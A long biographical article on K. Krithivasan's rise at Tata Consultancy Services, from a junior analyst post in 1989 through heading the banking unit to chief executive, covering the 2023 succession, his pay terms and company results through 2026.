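# K. Krithivasan's career at Tata Consultancy Services, from engineer to chief executive

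## Education and first roles at TCS

K. Krithivasan is an Indian engineer and the chief executive officer and managing director of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest IT-services company in India. He joined TCS in 1989 in a junior post in New Delhi, and on 1 June 2023 he became its fifth chief executive since its founding in 1968. Colleagues know him as Krithi.

### What TCS sells and who controls it

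TCS builds, runs and maintains software for other organisations under contract. It also takes over whole business processes for them, such as paying suppliers' invoices. In the financial year that ended in March 2026 it had revenue of ₹267,021 crore, or about US$29 billion (a crore is ten million), and it employed 584,519 people at the end of that year. In an interview for the Tata group's website, Tata Group's *In Conversation* (2025), Krithivasan said TCS had modernised 50 million lines of old code for one client and moved pensions for India's defence personnel onto an online portal that serves more than three million retired service members. Most of TCS's revenue comes from people's work on customers' systems. It also sells its own software, including a package for banks called BaNCS, but such products and platforms brought in only 12–15% of revenue in 2021.

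The company sorts that work mainly by its customers' industry, because a team that has built a payments system for one bank already knows the rules and vocabulary when it works for another. One group of units serves banks and insurers, and others serve manufacturers, retailers and so on. The trade calls each of these units a "vertical". DSCI's *Mr. Krishnan Ramanujam*, a profile of another TCS executive, describes one that covers retail, consumer goods, distribution, travel and logistics. Other units specialise in a technology, such as cloud computing, and lend their experts to the verticals that need them. TCS splits its largest verticals again by region. In July 2026, Krithivasan and the chief operating officer, Aarthi Subramanian, told staff that the banking and financial services unit for the Americas would be split in two, according to Reuters' *TCS rejigs leadership team, creates new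 business units* (2026). Baruah and Shinde's *The importance of being K Krithivasan* describes his 2023 reorganisation as a return to an older vertical structure.

Each of these units has three different kinds of job, and Krithivasan has done all of them. Suppose a bank wants a new system for approving loans. Sales staff find the bank, work out a price and win the contract. Delivery staff write, test and install the system, and are responsible for its cost, quality and launch date. A client manager looks after the bank for years afterwards, handling its complaints, renewing its contracts and noticing what it may want next. (TCS calls this last job "customer relationship management", a phrase that elsewhere usually means a kind of software.) The jobs conflict, because a low price or an early date that helps sales win the contract becomes a problem for delivery.

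TCS trades on the Indian stock exchanges, but Tata Sons, the Tata group's holding company, still owns about 72% of it, enough to carry any shareholder vote that requires a simple majority. Tata Sons set TCS up in 1968 and has received close to 80% of its dividend income from it. The two companies share a chairman, N. Chandrasekaran, so the chief executive of TCS works under the head of its parent company. Chandrasekaran was himself chief executive of TCS from 2009 to 2017. In September 2026, Tata Sons announced that he would stay as chairman for another five years, which reversed his earlier decision not to seek an extension. IANS's *Tata Sons confirms N Chandrasekaran’s reappointment as Chairman for another 5 years* (2026) presented the announcement as the possible start of a showdown with the Tata Trusts, the charities that own a majority of Tata Sons.

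### Degrees from Madras and Kanpur

Krithivasan comes from Trichy, in the southern state of Tamil Nadu, and went to school there, according to *Who Why in the News*, a short magazine profile from the time of his appointment. He then studied mechanical engineering in Coimbatore, in the same state. His official biographies, TCS's *K Krithivasan* and IIT Kanpur's *Mr. K. Krithivasan*, attribute his bachelor's degree to the University of Madras, while Free Press Journal's *Who is Krithi Krithivasan, the next CEO of TCS?* attributes it to the Coimbatore Institute of Technology. Both are right, because the institute taught him and the university, with which it was then affiliated, awarded the degree. Indiaspora's *K Krithivasan*, a profile by an organisation for the Indian diaspora, explains this arrangement and gives the year as 1985. He is the second graduate of the institute to lead TCS, after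 Chandrasekaran, according to the website of the research firm Everest Group.

For his master's degree he went to the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kanpur, one of the country's leading engineering schools, where he studied industrial and management engineering. Industrial engineers work out how to arrange existing machines, people, materials and money so that the whole operation runs well, while mechanical engineers design the machines themselves. An industrial engineer might decide in what order a workshop should process forty jobs on ten machines, how much stock a warehouse should hold when demand is uncertain, or how many clerks an office needs to keep queues tolerable. To do this, they use statistics and operations research, the mathematics of finding the best plan under constraints. The "management" half of the degree adds subjects such as accounting, economics and the behaviour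 of organisations.

These methods are easy to apply in a software business that has to schedule thousands of programmers, and Krithivasan was not the only one to bring them there. TCS has published a profile of Ravi Sundaram, a manager whose career it presents as a benchmark for running IT projects. Sundaram has a master's degree in industrial engineering and operations research from IIT Bombay.

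Indiaspora says Krithivasan graduated from IIT Kanpur in 1987, but the institute lists him as "MT/IME/1988", meaning a Master of Technology in industrial and management engineering in 1988. 1988 is the better date for the degree because the institute awarded it and keeps the register. He may have completed his studies in 1987 and received the degree the following year, but that is a guess. IIT Kanpur gave him its Distinguished Alumnus Award for 2024.

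Neither institution accounts for a smaller gap, of months or possibly two years, between his time at Kanpur and his joining TCS in 1989. In a March 2023 press release, TCS credited him with more than 34 years in the technology sector, "having joined Tata Consultancy Services in 1989". Taken literally, that puts his start very early in 1989 and leaves little room for an earlier technology job elsewhere, but a round number in a press release is weak evidence.

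### Delhi and North America, 1989 to 2000

Nearly all the dates for Krithivasan's early career come from the biography on TCS's website, which the company wrote after he became chief executive. The 2023 press release gives the year 1989 and lists roles in delivery, customer relationship management, large programme management and sales, without dating them. *Meet K Krithivasan, TCS' CEO-designate* (Shinde, 2023) repeats that list almost word for word, so it is not independent confirmation.

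According to TCS, Krithivasan started in New Delhi as an assistant system analyst. A systems analyst studies how a customer does something, such as recording a deposit, and writes a specification for programmers to work from. An assistant would do the simpler parts of this under supervision, and probably a good deal of programming and testing too. In Tata Group's *Engineering Growth* (2024), another in-house interview, Krithivasan said he had started as a trainee and that anyone who joins as one could become chief executive. Both descriptions could be accurate if TCS gave its graduate trainees the title of assistant system analyst, which would be ordinary practice.

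The next date is 1997. For the eight years before it, TCS gives one job title and one city, but no promotion, customer or project. This is the longest gap in the record of his early career, and he must have learned the trade in those years. Sundaram's career gives some idea of the usual path in delivery. He was a technical lead, then an offshore lead (in charge of the team in India that works for a customer abroad), a project manager and a programme manager. Krithivasan may have held the same roles, but no source confirms any of them.

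TCS was changing while Krithivasan worked there. *TATA SONS*, a report from about 2000 in the Indian trade magazine Dataquest, describes the company as a former exporter of "humanware" that had learned to carry out full projects. Exporting humanware meant sending programmers to a customer's offices to work under the customer's direction. When an Indian firm took responsibility for a whole project instead, it needed people who could plan and run large pieces of work.

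In 1997 Krithivasan moved to North America, where, in TCS's account, he "was soon promoted to Regional Manager for TCS Florida". A regional manager in this business usually wins contracts, looks after customers in a territory and oversees the staff who work on their premises. If the Florida post involved those duties, he probably first did the sales and client management on the company's list there, although TCS does not date the items on that list. Much of the industry's work in those years came from the "Y2K" problem, in which older programs that stored the year as two digits would have mistaken 2000 for 1900. ICMR's *Tata Consultancy Services Limited*, a business-school case study, records that in late 1998 TCS decided to concentrate on Y2K repairs and on converting systems to the euro. It is unknown whether the Florida office did such repairs, or for whom.

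Krithivasan's time in Los Angeles is harder to date. *Who Why in the News* has him starting in Delhi and spending some time in Los Angeles before moving to Chennai. It does not mention Florida, and the company's biography does not mention Los Angeles, but the two accounts are compatible. He could have landed in California in 1997 and gone on to Florida with the promotion, or gone to Los Angeles after Florida. The Los Angeles period is plausible, but it cannot be placed in a chronology with confidence because only one brief source mentions it, without dates.

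The date of his return to India is also unclear. According to Shinde, he was based in Chennai, one of the company's biggest centres by staff, when TCS named him as its next chief executive in March 2023. He could have moved there at any point in the previous two decades.

### E-business delivery and large programmes, 2000 to 2004

In 2000 Krithivasan became the company's head of delivery for e-business, a fashionable term at the time for most commercial uses of the web. These included taking shop orders online, letting bank customers see their accounts in a browser, and linking a manufacturer's stock records to its suppliers'. The hard part was often connecting the web page to older systems not designed for public use.

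The post mattered because of its timing. Y2K work had a fixed deadline, after which IT-services firms needed something else to sell. According to ICMR, TCS had already made e-business a major focus in the late 1990s and put web access on all its products. Dataquest described the company as moving into e-commerce "albeit slowly" and linked the shift to a dent in its growth, which came to 23% in 1999–2000. Krithivasan therefore took charge of delivering the work in a business that TCS had picked for growth but had not yet fully built. By 2008 the company's e-business revenue exceeded US$500 million a year. He had left the post four years earlier, and there are no published figures for his time in it, so it is impossible to tell how much his work contributed to that growth.

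A delivery head usually oversees projects rather than running them personally. He assigns people to projects, checks that the estimates behind bids are realistic, sets the working methods that every team must follow, and steps in when a project runs late or over budget. According to IIT Kanpur, Krithivasan "established best practices for large programs" in this role.

A programme here is a set of projects that have to fit together. A bank that replaces its main accounting system needs new software, but it also has to move millions of customer records, reconnect its cash machines, retrain its branch staff and keep the old system running until the new one is safe. Each of these is a project with its own manager, and a delay in one can stop all the others. The programme manager mostly coordinates the projects, settling which must wait for others, who may approve a change, and what happens if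 the records are not ready on the planned weekend. "Best practices" would normally mean standard ways of handling such things, so that the next team need not invent them. The institute does not specify which practices Krithivasan introduced or on which programmes he tried them. Its statement comes from an award citation, which is written to praise, so it is better evidence of what he worked on than of how well he did it.

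Rajesh Gopinathan, who preceded Krithivasan as chief executive, said in TCS's 2023 announcement that they had worked together "over the last two decades", or since about 2003. Krithivasan has said little about how he got each post. "I have never said no to any opportunity that has come my way," he told Tata Group in 2024. The remark suggests that the company proposed the moves and he accepted them, but he didn't link it to any particular job.

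In 2004, the year TCS went public, the company promoted him to head its BFSI Solution Centre, which covered banking, financial services and insurance. *Who Why in the News* also mentions that he headed the "Industry Solutions Unit" for banking and financial services before he took charge of the whole banking business. It gives no dates, and the unit may be the 2004 centre under another name or a separate, more senior post.

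## Head of the banking, financial services and insurance business

Krithivasan took charge of the TCS business that serves banks, other financial firms and insurers between mid-2017 and mid-2018. TCS's *Annual Report 2017-2018* (2018) lists him as the head of that business, but the previous year's report does not. He still held the post, with the title of president, when TCS named him its next chief executive in March 2023.

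It is unclear whom Krithivasan replaced. Rajesh Gopinathan, who became chief executive in 2017, reorganised the company's teams in his first full year and may have created the job in that form rather than filled a vacancy.

Krithivasan earlier headed the Industry Solutions Unit for banking and financial services, which was probably one part of the business he later ran. TCS groups several such units under one business head, as India Infoline's *TCS implements new operating structure under CEO K Krithivasan's leadership* shows. The unit head's title was still in use in July 2026, when TCS split the Americas part of the banking business. Outlook Business' *TCS reshuffles top leadership, creates new AI-focused business units* gives that title to Rakesh Kumar, one of the managers concerned. The post was therefore probably separate from, and more senior than, Krithivasan's job running the solution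 centre he took over in 2004. Its dates are unknown, and little else is recorded about his work between 2004 and 2017.

The business he took over did not include everything TCS sold to banks. The company's 2018 list of business heads included a separate group, "BFSI Platforms", under Suresh Muthuswami, which presumably handled the company's own software for banks and insurers, such as BaNCS. That division makes it harder to say which of the large contracts of the period were his.

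### What a unit head answers for

Ronak Doshi, a partner at Everest Group, called Krithivasan a "client-facing P&L owner". A P&L (profit and loss) owner is responsible for both the revenue and the costs of a business, so he has to resolve conflicts between sales and delivery. He answers for the loss on an underpriced contract, but if he protects the profit by putting too few people on the work, the bank may not renew.

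In the year to March 2022, TCS had revenue of $10,072 million from banks, financial firms and insurers, according to its *Integrated IFRS Annual Report 2022-23* (2023). After the costs that TCS charged to this line of business, about $2.7 billion remained, a margin of 26.8%. At least three of the company's other five industry segments had higher margins that year.

Pay and benefits made up about three-quarters of TCS's operating costs in FY2023, so the profit on a contract depends heavily on who does the work, how senior they are and which country they work in. Staffing was especially hard in the last two years of Krithivasan's tenure, because rival firms were hiring each other's engineers. A fifth of TCS's IT-services staff left in the year to March 2023. The company had hired more than 110,000 new engineers the year before and trained them itself. Recruitment was company-wide, but each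 unit had to place the recruits on customers' projects and cover for the people who had left.

NDTV's *5 Facts About K Krithivasan, TCS's New CEO* lists his duties as financial performance, growth strategy, market positioning and "customer mindshare", or how readily customers think of TCS when they have work to contract out. *Who Why in the News* has almost the same list, so both probably drew on company text. The list describes the post rather than what he achieved in it.

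### The $11 billion portfolio

*Who Why in the News* puts his portfolio at $11 billion. But siliconindia's *Krithivasan set for the next TCS chief* gives the banking unit's share of TCS revenue as 31.5%, which is $8.8 billion of the company's FY2023 revenue of $27.9 billion. The difference of about $2 billion is too large to be due to rounding.

The $11 billion figure fits the annual report. Revenue from banking, financial services and insurance grew 5.9% in FY2023 from $10,072 million the year before, which gives about $10.7 billion, or 38% of the company's revenue. So the $11 billion is the reported segment revenue, rounded up, and the 31.5% must measure something narrower.

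TCS does not explain the narrower figure in its annual report, but the structure it adopted later in 2023 suggests a possible reason. The company divided Krithivasan's old business into one group for the Americas, under Susheel Vasudevan, and another for the UK, Europe and Australia, under Shankar NS. Neither group covers India, the Middle East or Africa, where TCS also has bank customers. Both figures can be right if the 31.5% excludes revenue from banks in those markets. It may also exclude some revenue from software platforms.

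The segment in TCS's accounts groups revenue by the customer's industry, regardless of which manager is responsible for it. The $11 billion figure therefore fairly describes what TCS earned from financial firms, but the business that reported to Krithivasan may have been closer to $9 billion. It was the company's largest business by either figure.

### Growth and the boom of 2020 to 2022

His unit grew more slowly than the rest of TCS in both his first year or so and his last. In FY2018 its revenue rose 3.2% in constant currency (excluding the effect of exchange-rate changes), against 6.7% for the whole company. Retail grew even more slowly, at 1.5%, while the other six industries averaged 13.2%. Krithivasan bears little responsibility for that year's result, since he had been in the job for a few months at most.

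FY2023 is a better test, because by then he had run the business for about five years. Its revenue grew 5.9% in dollars, compared with 8.6% for TCS as a whole and about 10.4% for everything outside banking. Retail grew 12.8%, and life sciences and healthcare grew 11.0%. Of the industries that TCS reported by name, only manufacturing grew more slowly, at 5.5%.

Weak European currencies that year account for some of this. TCS as a whole grew 13.7% in constant currency, five percentage points more than in dollars. If banks made up an unusually large part of its work in Britain and the euro area, the dollar figures understate the banking unit's growth more than that of other units. Banking was also by far the largest segment, and its 5.9% growth added nearly $600 million in revenue, more than any other segment added.

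It is harder to tell how much of the growth over the whole period was due to Krithivasan, because demand for IT services rose and fell across the industry. TCS's revenue grew 5% in FY2020 and less than 1% in FY2021, the first full year of the pandemic. It then grew 16% in FY2022, as companies moved their systems to the cloud and rebuilt their customer websites and apps. Demand that year was strong enough that the banking business would have done well under a head of ordinary ability.

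A comparison with Wipro, a competitor based in Bangalore, gives a rough idea of how much of the unit's growth came from the market. TCS's banking revenue rose 14.6% in rupees in FY2023, according to BW Businessworld. Wipro's *Integrated Annual Report 2022-23* (2023) records a 14.8% rise in IT services revenue for the same year. The rupee's fall against the dollar made both companies' growth look better. On these numbers, Krithivasan's unit roughly kept pace with the market in his last year as its head, though Wipro's figure covers all its industries and a comparison with other firms' banking units would be fairer.

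### Large contracts with insurers

The biggest contracts of his tenure were similar deals with life insurers. A life insurer may have to keep records, answer letters and pay claims on a policy for forty years, often on several old systems inherited from insurers it bought. It can pay TCS to move the policies onto one modern system and then administer them. TCS takes on considerable risk, because it pays for the move early and earns the money back over many years.

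In the year to March 2018 TCS signed a contract of this sort with the American insurer Transamerica, which Gopinathan described to shareholders as the company's largest ever. In the last quarter of that year it signed a ten-year contract, worth more than £500 million and covering over four million policies, with M&G Prudential, a British insurer and fund manager. Krithivasan may not yet have been in the job when the negotiations began. Muthuswami's platforms group probably had a large part in both contracts, because they involved moving customers onto a new digital system. In June 2023, a few weeks after Krithivasan became chief executive, TCS and Transamerica agreed to end their contract early.

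The third large contract came in FY2023, near the end of his tenure. Phoenix Group, a British pensions and savings company that was already a customer, hired TCS to move the three million policies of its ReAssure business onto a system based on BaNCS and administer them. Dataquest's *DQ Top 20 RANK 1* cites reports that the deal was worth more than $700 million and was TCS's largest in the UK for three years. As head of the unit that served insurers, Krithivasan would normally have had a say in the price and terms, but there is no public account of what he did on any of the three contracts.

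### Two purchases in November 2020

When TCS announced his promotion, it said he sat on the boards of three subsidiaries: TCS Ireland, TCS Technology Solutions AG and TCS Iberoamerica. The first two seem to come from deals that TCS announced within three days of each other, in which it took over the technology staff of financial firms for almost nothing.

On 9 November 2020, Deutsche Bank (2020) announced that it would sell TCS all the shares of Postbank Systems AG, which had about 1,500 employees. Postbank Systems was the internal IT department of Postbank, Deutsche Bank's retail brand (Telangana Today, *TCS acquires Postbank Systems*, 2021). Deutsche Bank was moving Postbank's customers onto its own systems and no longer wanted a second IT department. TCS completed the purchase on 1 January 2021 (TCS, 2021).

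TCS (2020) announced the second deal on 12 November, saying it would take over the staff and some assets of Pramerica Systems Ireland, in Letterkenny. Pramerica belonged to Prudential Financial, an American insurer unrelated to the British Prudential. More than 1,500 people were to move to TCS. According to IDA Ireland (2020), the state agency for foreign investment, they would continue to work for Prudential Financial and also serve other TCS customers.

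Computer Weekly's *TCS acquires Prudential Financial tech operation unit for free* reported that TCS paid €1 for Postbank Systems and nothing for Pramerica. The prices were low because an internal IT department has a large payroll and usually no outside customers, so the seller is mainly getting rid of a cost. The buyer gets trained staff who know the customer's systems, but it has to find enough work to pay them. Finding that work was probably the harder part of the German deal, since the bank planned to retire the platform those employees ran.

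TCS Technology Solutions AG is very probably Postbank Systems under a new name. TCS bought the whole German company, was unlikely to keep the Postbank name, and later had a subsidiary of the same legal form. Krithivasan sat on the subsidiary's supervisory board and did not run the company himself. In a German AG, the supervisory board appoints and oversees the management board, which runs the company.

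In Ireland, by contrast, Prudential kept the Pramerica company, as Business Standard reported, and only the staff and some of the assets moved to TCS. TCS therefore needed its own Irish company to employ them. This was probably TCS Ireland, though no announcement of the deal names it. TCS Iberoamerica has no apparent link to either purchase, and its name suggests that it handles business in Latin America and Spain.

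Krithivasan spoke for TCS on the Irish deal. He called Ireland "uniquely positioned to play a leading role in the digital economy", and IBS Intelligence quoted him promising the Letterkenny staff "immense career growth opportunities". N.G. Subramaniam, the chief operating officer, commented for TCS on the German deal, according to India Empire's *TCS to acquire Postbank Systems in Germany*. Nothing published shows who negotiated either deal. Krithivasan's board seats suggest he had some responsibility for the new businesses afterwards, but large companies often give senior executives such seats routinely.

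### What outsiders said of him

Doshi's opinion is the most informative from outside the company, because he had dealt with Krithivasan for five years. He said that clients respected Krithivasan and found him easy to reach, that he cared about results, and that he let his managers act in the client's interest. These qualities suit the job, but Doshi gave no example of a contract saved or a customer won. Research firms like his also depend on access to the executives they write about, and he was speaking to a reporter about the incoming head of India's largest IT company.

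Other comments from that week are less informative about his work. Shinde reported that people described him as "humble" and "kind". Pareekh Jain, an industry analyst quoted in Deccan Herald's *TCS CEO Rajesh Gopinathan resigns*, gave a reason for the choice that would have applied to anyone in Krithivasan's post. He thought it logical to promote the head of banking because TCS earned more from financial firms than any other global IT-services company did.

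No client seems to have publicly assessed Krithivasan by name. The closest is a statement on the Irish deal by Stacey Goodman, Prudential Financial's chief information officer, which praised the staff in Letterkenny.

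## The change of chief executive in 2023

Krithivasan became chief executive because his predecessor, Rajesh Gopinathan, resigned in March 2023 with almost four years of his term left. Gopinathan had held the post since 21 February 2017. In October 2021 the board reappointed him for another five years, to February 2027. It asked shareholders to approve the reappointment in an online vote, through TCS's *Notice of Postal Ballot* of March 2022, and they did so that April.

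### The announcement of 16 March

TCS told the stock exchanges on the evening of Thursday 16 March 2023 that Gopinathan was leaving as chief executive. TCS's *Disclosure under Regulation 30* (2023) gives his reason as "to pursue other interests". The board met the same day and, on the advice of its nomination and remuneration committee, named Krithivasan CEO designate. He was to work alongside Gopinathan at first and take over during the financial year that began on 1 April. Gopinathan would stay for six months, until 15 September, to help. His contract required six months' notice, so the length of the handover may owe more to the contract than to any view of how much help Krithivasan needed.

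At a press conference the next day, Gopinathan said he had decided long before to step down "the day my mind is not fully into the job". He wanted to leave before the new financial year so that his successor would have the "full runway". In the press release he had mentioned "a few ideas" for the next phase of his life, but at the press conference, according to Deccan Herald, he said he had "no clue" what he would do. The two statements are compatible, since he could have had ideas without a plan. Business Today's *As Rajesh Gopinathan steps down as TCS CEO* quotes him as saying he also planned to rest and spend time with his family. None of these statements explains what had changed since he accepted a second term.

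Some analysts suspected another reason. In April 2022 Gopinathan had reorganised TCS into four groups, including "relationship incubation" and "enterprise growth". Peter Bendor-Samuel, the chief executive of Everest Group, complained that under this structure "it is hard to find who is in charge". TCS had also been growing more slowly than its rival Infosys, as Mudgill noted in *Will TCS shares hit hard after CEO Rajesh Gopinathan's unexpected exit* (2023). Either problem might have made Gopinathan want to leave, or the board want him to, but nobody has produced evidence that either did. Analysts also disagreed about whether the reorganisation had failed, and the broker Motilal Oswal expected TCS to keep benefiting from it.

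### Why the press called it a surprise

Sethuraman (2023), reporting for Reuters, called Gopinathan's resignation an "unexpected move", and most other coverage used similar words. He was 51, and TCS directors can stay until 65. His predecessor, N. Chandrasekaran, had left the post to become chairman of Tata Sons.

The company's results also gave no sign that Gopinathan was in trouble as chief executive. Annual revenue rose 59%, from $17.6 billion in the year before he took over to $27.9 billion in his last full year. Sethuraman's "almost doubled" presumably refers to revenue in rupees, which lost value against the dollar over the period. The shares gained about 165% during his tenure, while the Sensex, the Bombay Stock Exchange's main index, gained a little over 100%.

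Other IT firms were changing their leaders too. A week earlier Mohit Joshi, a president of Infosys, had left to become the next chief executive of Tech Mahindra, according to Rediff's *TCS boss Rajesh Gopinathan quits; K Krithivasan named CEO-designate* (2023). In January, Cognizant had appointed another former Infosys president, S. Ravi Kumar. Both companies hired from a competitor, whereas TCS promoted one of its own managers, as it had in 2017.

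### Bank failures and slower spending

TCS was about to hand control to the head of its banking unit, which brought in nearly a third of its revenue, or more under the wider definition in its accounts. Silicon Valley Bank, which served American technology start-ups, failed on 10 March 2023, six days before the announcement. Signature Bank in New York failed two days later. On 19 March, UBS agreed to take over Credit Suisse in a rescue arranged by the Swiss government. S&P Global linked these events to a fall in the market value of most of Asia's largest banks that quarter.

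TCS's direct exposure was small. Analysts at J.P. Morgan estimated that American regional banks accounted for 2–3% of revenue at TCS and Infosys, the highest share among large Indian IT firms, according to Reuters' *India's TCS, Infosys have highest exposure to U.S. regional banks* (2023). For TCS that would be roughly $560–840 million a year. The analysts estimated that Silicon Valley Bank alone accounted for 0.1–0.2% of revenue, or at most $56 million for TCS, less than a day's revenue. They thought TCS might have to make a provision, setting aside money for bills the bank might never pay.

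A bigger danger was that healthy banks would get nervous and postpone projects. The broker Kotak, quoted by Fortune India, thought the crisis could take one or two percentage points off a growth forecast of 8%. Customers in other industries were already cutting back because they feared a recession. Gartner, a research firm, had lowered its forecast for growth in worldwide IT spending that year from 5.1% to 2.4%. Gopinathan described any slowdown as part of a normal business cycle.

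TCS was already slowing when the banks failed. TCS (2023) reported in April that its revenue grew 10.7% year on year in constant currency in the first three months of 2023, compared with 13.7% for the full financial year. Growth in revenue from banks and insurers was lower by about the same amount, at 9.1% for the quarter compared with 11.8% for the year. The bank failures can explain little of this, because they came in the last three weeks of the quarter. The workforce had also almost stopped growing. TCS added a net 22,600 employees over the year, but only 821 of them in that quarter.

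TCS still signed $10 billion of contracts in the same quarter, the most in any quarter of that year, and Krithivasan pointed this out to shareholders in June. A customer short of money may cancel a new app, but it may also give more of its routine work to one large supplier in return for a lower price. TCS said clients were doing this, and Motilal Oswal recommended the shares partly for that reason. Such contracts bring in revenue over several years, so they could not immediately make up for the projects that customers put off.

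### The case for Krithivasan

Gopinathan told reporters that the board had decided unanimously and knew the candidates well. He said in Fortune India that the top 10 to 15 managers appeared before the board many times a year and that Chandrasekaran had known each of them for decades. TCS has not published the names of the other candidates.

Brokers outside the company made much the same case, as Mudgill reported in *TCS CEO designate K Krithivasan is first among equals* (2023). Nuvama called him the "natural/perfect choice" because he ran the largest unit. Kotak said that he had grown it consistently and was a clear front-runner if Gopinathan ever stepped down. With an insider in charge, customers would keep the managers they knew, and TCS would not need a year to teach a newcomer how it worked. ICICI Securities credited TCS with planning its successions well in advance, which may be true,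 though Nirmal Bang, another broker, had known of Krithivasan for years without realising that TCS was grooming him for the job.

Kotak also thought Krithivasan had probably been a key candidate in 2017, given the size of his portfolio. This argument is weak because he did not yet head the banking business, and so did not have that portfolio, when the board chose Gopinathan in January 2017. The board may have considered him anyway, but there is no record that it did.

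### Analysts' doubts

Most of the doubts about Krithivasan concerned his age. He was 58 when TCS named him and 59 when he took office, which made him the oldest person to become its chief executive, according to IIFL's *K Krithivasan assumes charge as new CEO of TCS from June 1* (2023). Motilal Oswal pointed out that S. Ramadorai had been 51 on his appointment, and Chandrasekaran and Gopinathan in their mid-forties. It expected Krithivasan to serve six or seven years, and Gopinathan said five or six. Under the company's present policy, he can serve until he turns 65 on 5 May 2029, just under six years after taking office. That is long enough to carry out a strategy, but a chief executive with a known leaving date may find it harder to start anything that will take a decade to produce results.

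The broker CLSA also raised the question of the senior managers' ages. N. Ganapathy Subramaniam, the chief operating officer and Chandrasekaran's brother, was due to retire in May 2024, the day before his 65th birthday. Krithivasan would lose his most experienced colleague within a year of taking over. Kotak warned that managers passed over for the top job often leave, but thought this less likely when the person chosen had been the obvious successor.

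Krithivasan had run the banking business for five years and knew the other industries less well. He acknowledged this, saying that he would use the handover to learn about the rest of the company and that there might be glitches for a quarter or two. He promised no major change of strategy or organisation "in the immediate future", but Citi's analysts said investors would watch for one. He reorganised the company later that year.

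J.P. Morgan was the most pessimistic. Its analysts said the departure "adds volatility" at a bad time and should cause a "derating", meaning investors would pay less for each rupee of the company's profit. On the first day, 17 March, the shares were down only 0.3% by mid-morning and closed slightly lower, at ₹3,175. They had already lost about 9% in the month before, mostly for other reasons, since nobody outside the company knew Gopinathan was leaving. Kotak still valued the shares at ₹3,500 and Motilal Oswal at ₹3,810.

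### How earlier chief executives reached the post

Gopinathan rose through finance. He has an engineering degree and an MBA, joined the Tata group's in-house consultancy in 1996 and moved to TCS in 2001. He was chief financial officer from 2013 until he became chief executive. A finance chief sees every unit's accounts and deals with investors every quarter, but does not have to win customers or rescue late projects. Krithivasan had done both for more than three decades, on what Nirmal Bang called the "business side", but he had seen most of the company only from inside one part of it.

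Chandrasekaran's path was closer to Krithivasan's. He also rose inside TCS, but as chief operating officer he was responsible for the whole company's operations before he became chief executive in 2009. Krithivasan never had that responsibility before his promotion. Chandrasekaran was also about 13 years younger when he took office, which left him time to run TCS for more than seven years and then move up to Tata Sons. Krithivasan is much less likely to have a similar second career there, because he will be in his sixties when he leaves TCS.

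All three were insiders. Among the largest Indian IT firms, only HCL Technologies had followed the same practice, according to Nirmal Bang.

### From designate to chief executive

On 12 April 2023, the day TCS published its annual results, the board set Krithivasan's start date as chief executive and managing director at 1 June and his term at five years. That gave him 11 weeks as designate, followed by three and a half months in which he could still call on Gopinathan. He took over two months into the financial year, so he had slightly less than the full financial year that Gopinathan had wanted for him. He planned to move from Chennai to Mumbai, where TCS is based. Neither man has described in any detail how they divided the work in the weeks before the handover.

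Under Indian company law, a board can appoint a director between shareholder meetings, but that "additional director" holds office only until the next annual general meeting. Krithivasan therefore needed two shareholder votes, one to keep him on the board and one to approve his appointment as chief executive and his pay. The board proposed both in TCS's *Annual General Meeting Notice, Integrated Annual Report 2022-23* (2023). If the first vote had failed, he would normally have lost his job too, because his terms tied his employment to his seat on the board.

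The two resolutions were unlikely to fail, since each needed only a simple majority and Tata Sons could supply one by itself. The meeting took place by video on 29 June, four weeks after Krithivasan had started work as chief executive. Of TCS's more than 2.6 million shareholders, 265 attended. TCS's *Proceedings and details of voting results of the twenty-eighth Annual General Meeting* (2023) records that both resolutions passed.

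### Pay and notice

Krithivasan's basic salary started at ₹10 lakh a month (₹1 million, or about US$12,000 at the time). The board could raise it each April, up to ₹16 lakh, based on his performance and the company's. His starting salary was lower than Gopinathan's second-term salary of ₹13.5 lakh, which had a ceiling of ₹20 lakh, and lower than the ₹12.5 lakh that Subramaniam had received since February 2022 in the more junior post of chief operating officer. TCS gave no reason, but the most likely one is that the other two were in their second terms and had already had several years of increases.

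Allowances could be worth more than his basic salary. If TCS did not house him, it would pay up to 85% of the basic salary for rent and household costs, and other benefits, such as travel and club fees, could add 55%. At the starting salary, basic pay and allowances together come to a maximum of ₹2.88 crore a year, excluding pension contributions, medical costs and a car.

The largest part of a TCS chief executive's pay is usually the commission, a yearly payment linked to the company's net profit. The board sets the amount within legal limits after judging his performance, and the notice contains no formula. Gopinathan, for example, received ₹20.37 crore in the year to March 2021. On the salary he had from 2022, his basic pay and capped allowances would have come to about ₹3.9 crore, so commission probably made up around four-fifths of the total. Krithivasan's terms had the same structure,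 so his basic salary is a poor guide to his total pay.

Either Krithivasan or TCS could end the contract with six months' notice, and TCS could pay him for the six months instead. TCS could also dismiss him without notice for gross negligence or misconduct. When he was appointed, he owned 11,232 TCS shares, worth about ₹3.6 crore at the March price, and held no directorships at other Indian companies.

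## Chief executive from June 2023 to December 2026

TCS has become slightly more profitable under Krithivasan, but it has grown slowly and employs fewer people than when he took over. In the table below, headcount is for the last day of each period. The margins leave out one-off charges, such as legal settlements and severance pay.

| Period | Revenue (₹ crore) | Operating margin | Headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
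| FY2023 | 225,458 | 24.1% | 614,795 |
| FY2024 | 240,893 | 24.6% | 601,546 |
| FY2025 | 255,324 | 24.3% | 607,979 |
| FY2026 | 267,021 | 25.0% | 584,519 |
| July–September 2026 | 73,188 | 24.0% | 598,056 |

### Growth and margins

The revenue column overstates growth under him because the rupee lost value over these years. From FY2023, Gopinathan's last full year, to FY2026, revenue rose 18% in rupees but only about 7.5% in dollars. In constant currency, TCS (2024) reported growth of 3.4% for FY2024, down from 13.7% the year before, and TCS (2026) reported a 2.4% fall for FY2026.

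TCS's *Financial capital*, a chapter of its annual report, attributes most of that fall to the end of a large programme in India, almost certainly the 4G network it built for the state telecoms operator BSNL. India brought in 8.6% of revenue in FY2025, so the 28.6% drop that followed there took about two and a half percentage points off the total. Revenue from the rest of the world was therefore flat. India had also made Krithivasan's first year look better, with revenue there growing 20.2% while revenue from North America, the largest market, fell 0.2%. His old banking business shrank by 1.0% in FY2024 and grew by 1.0% in FY2026.

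Rivals slowed too. Infosys grew 1.4% in constant currency in FY2024 and 4.2% in FY2025, while HCL Technologies grew 5.0% and 4.7%. TCS grew 3.4% and 4.2%, which put it between them in the first year and level with Infosys in the second. TCS started FY2027 well, growing 3.2% in April–June 2026 from a year earlier. In October, Infosys cut its growth forecast for the same financial year to 1–2%, according to IANS's *Infosys posts flat PAT at Rs 7,823 crore* (2026). TCS also had a higher margin than Infosys in July–September, at 24% against 21%, according to Dhruvaraj's *India’s IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (2026).

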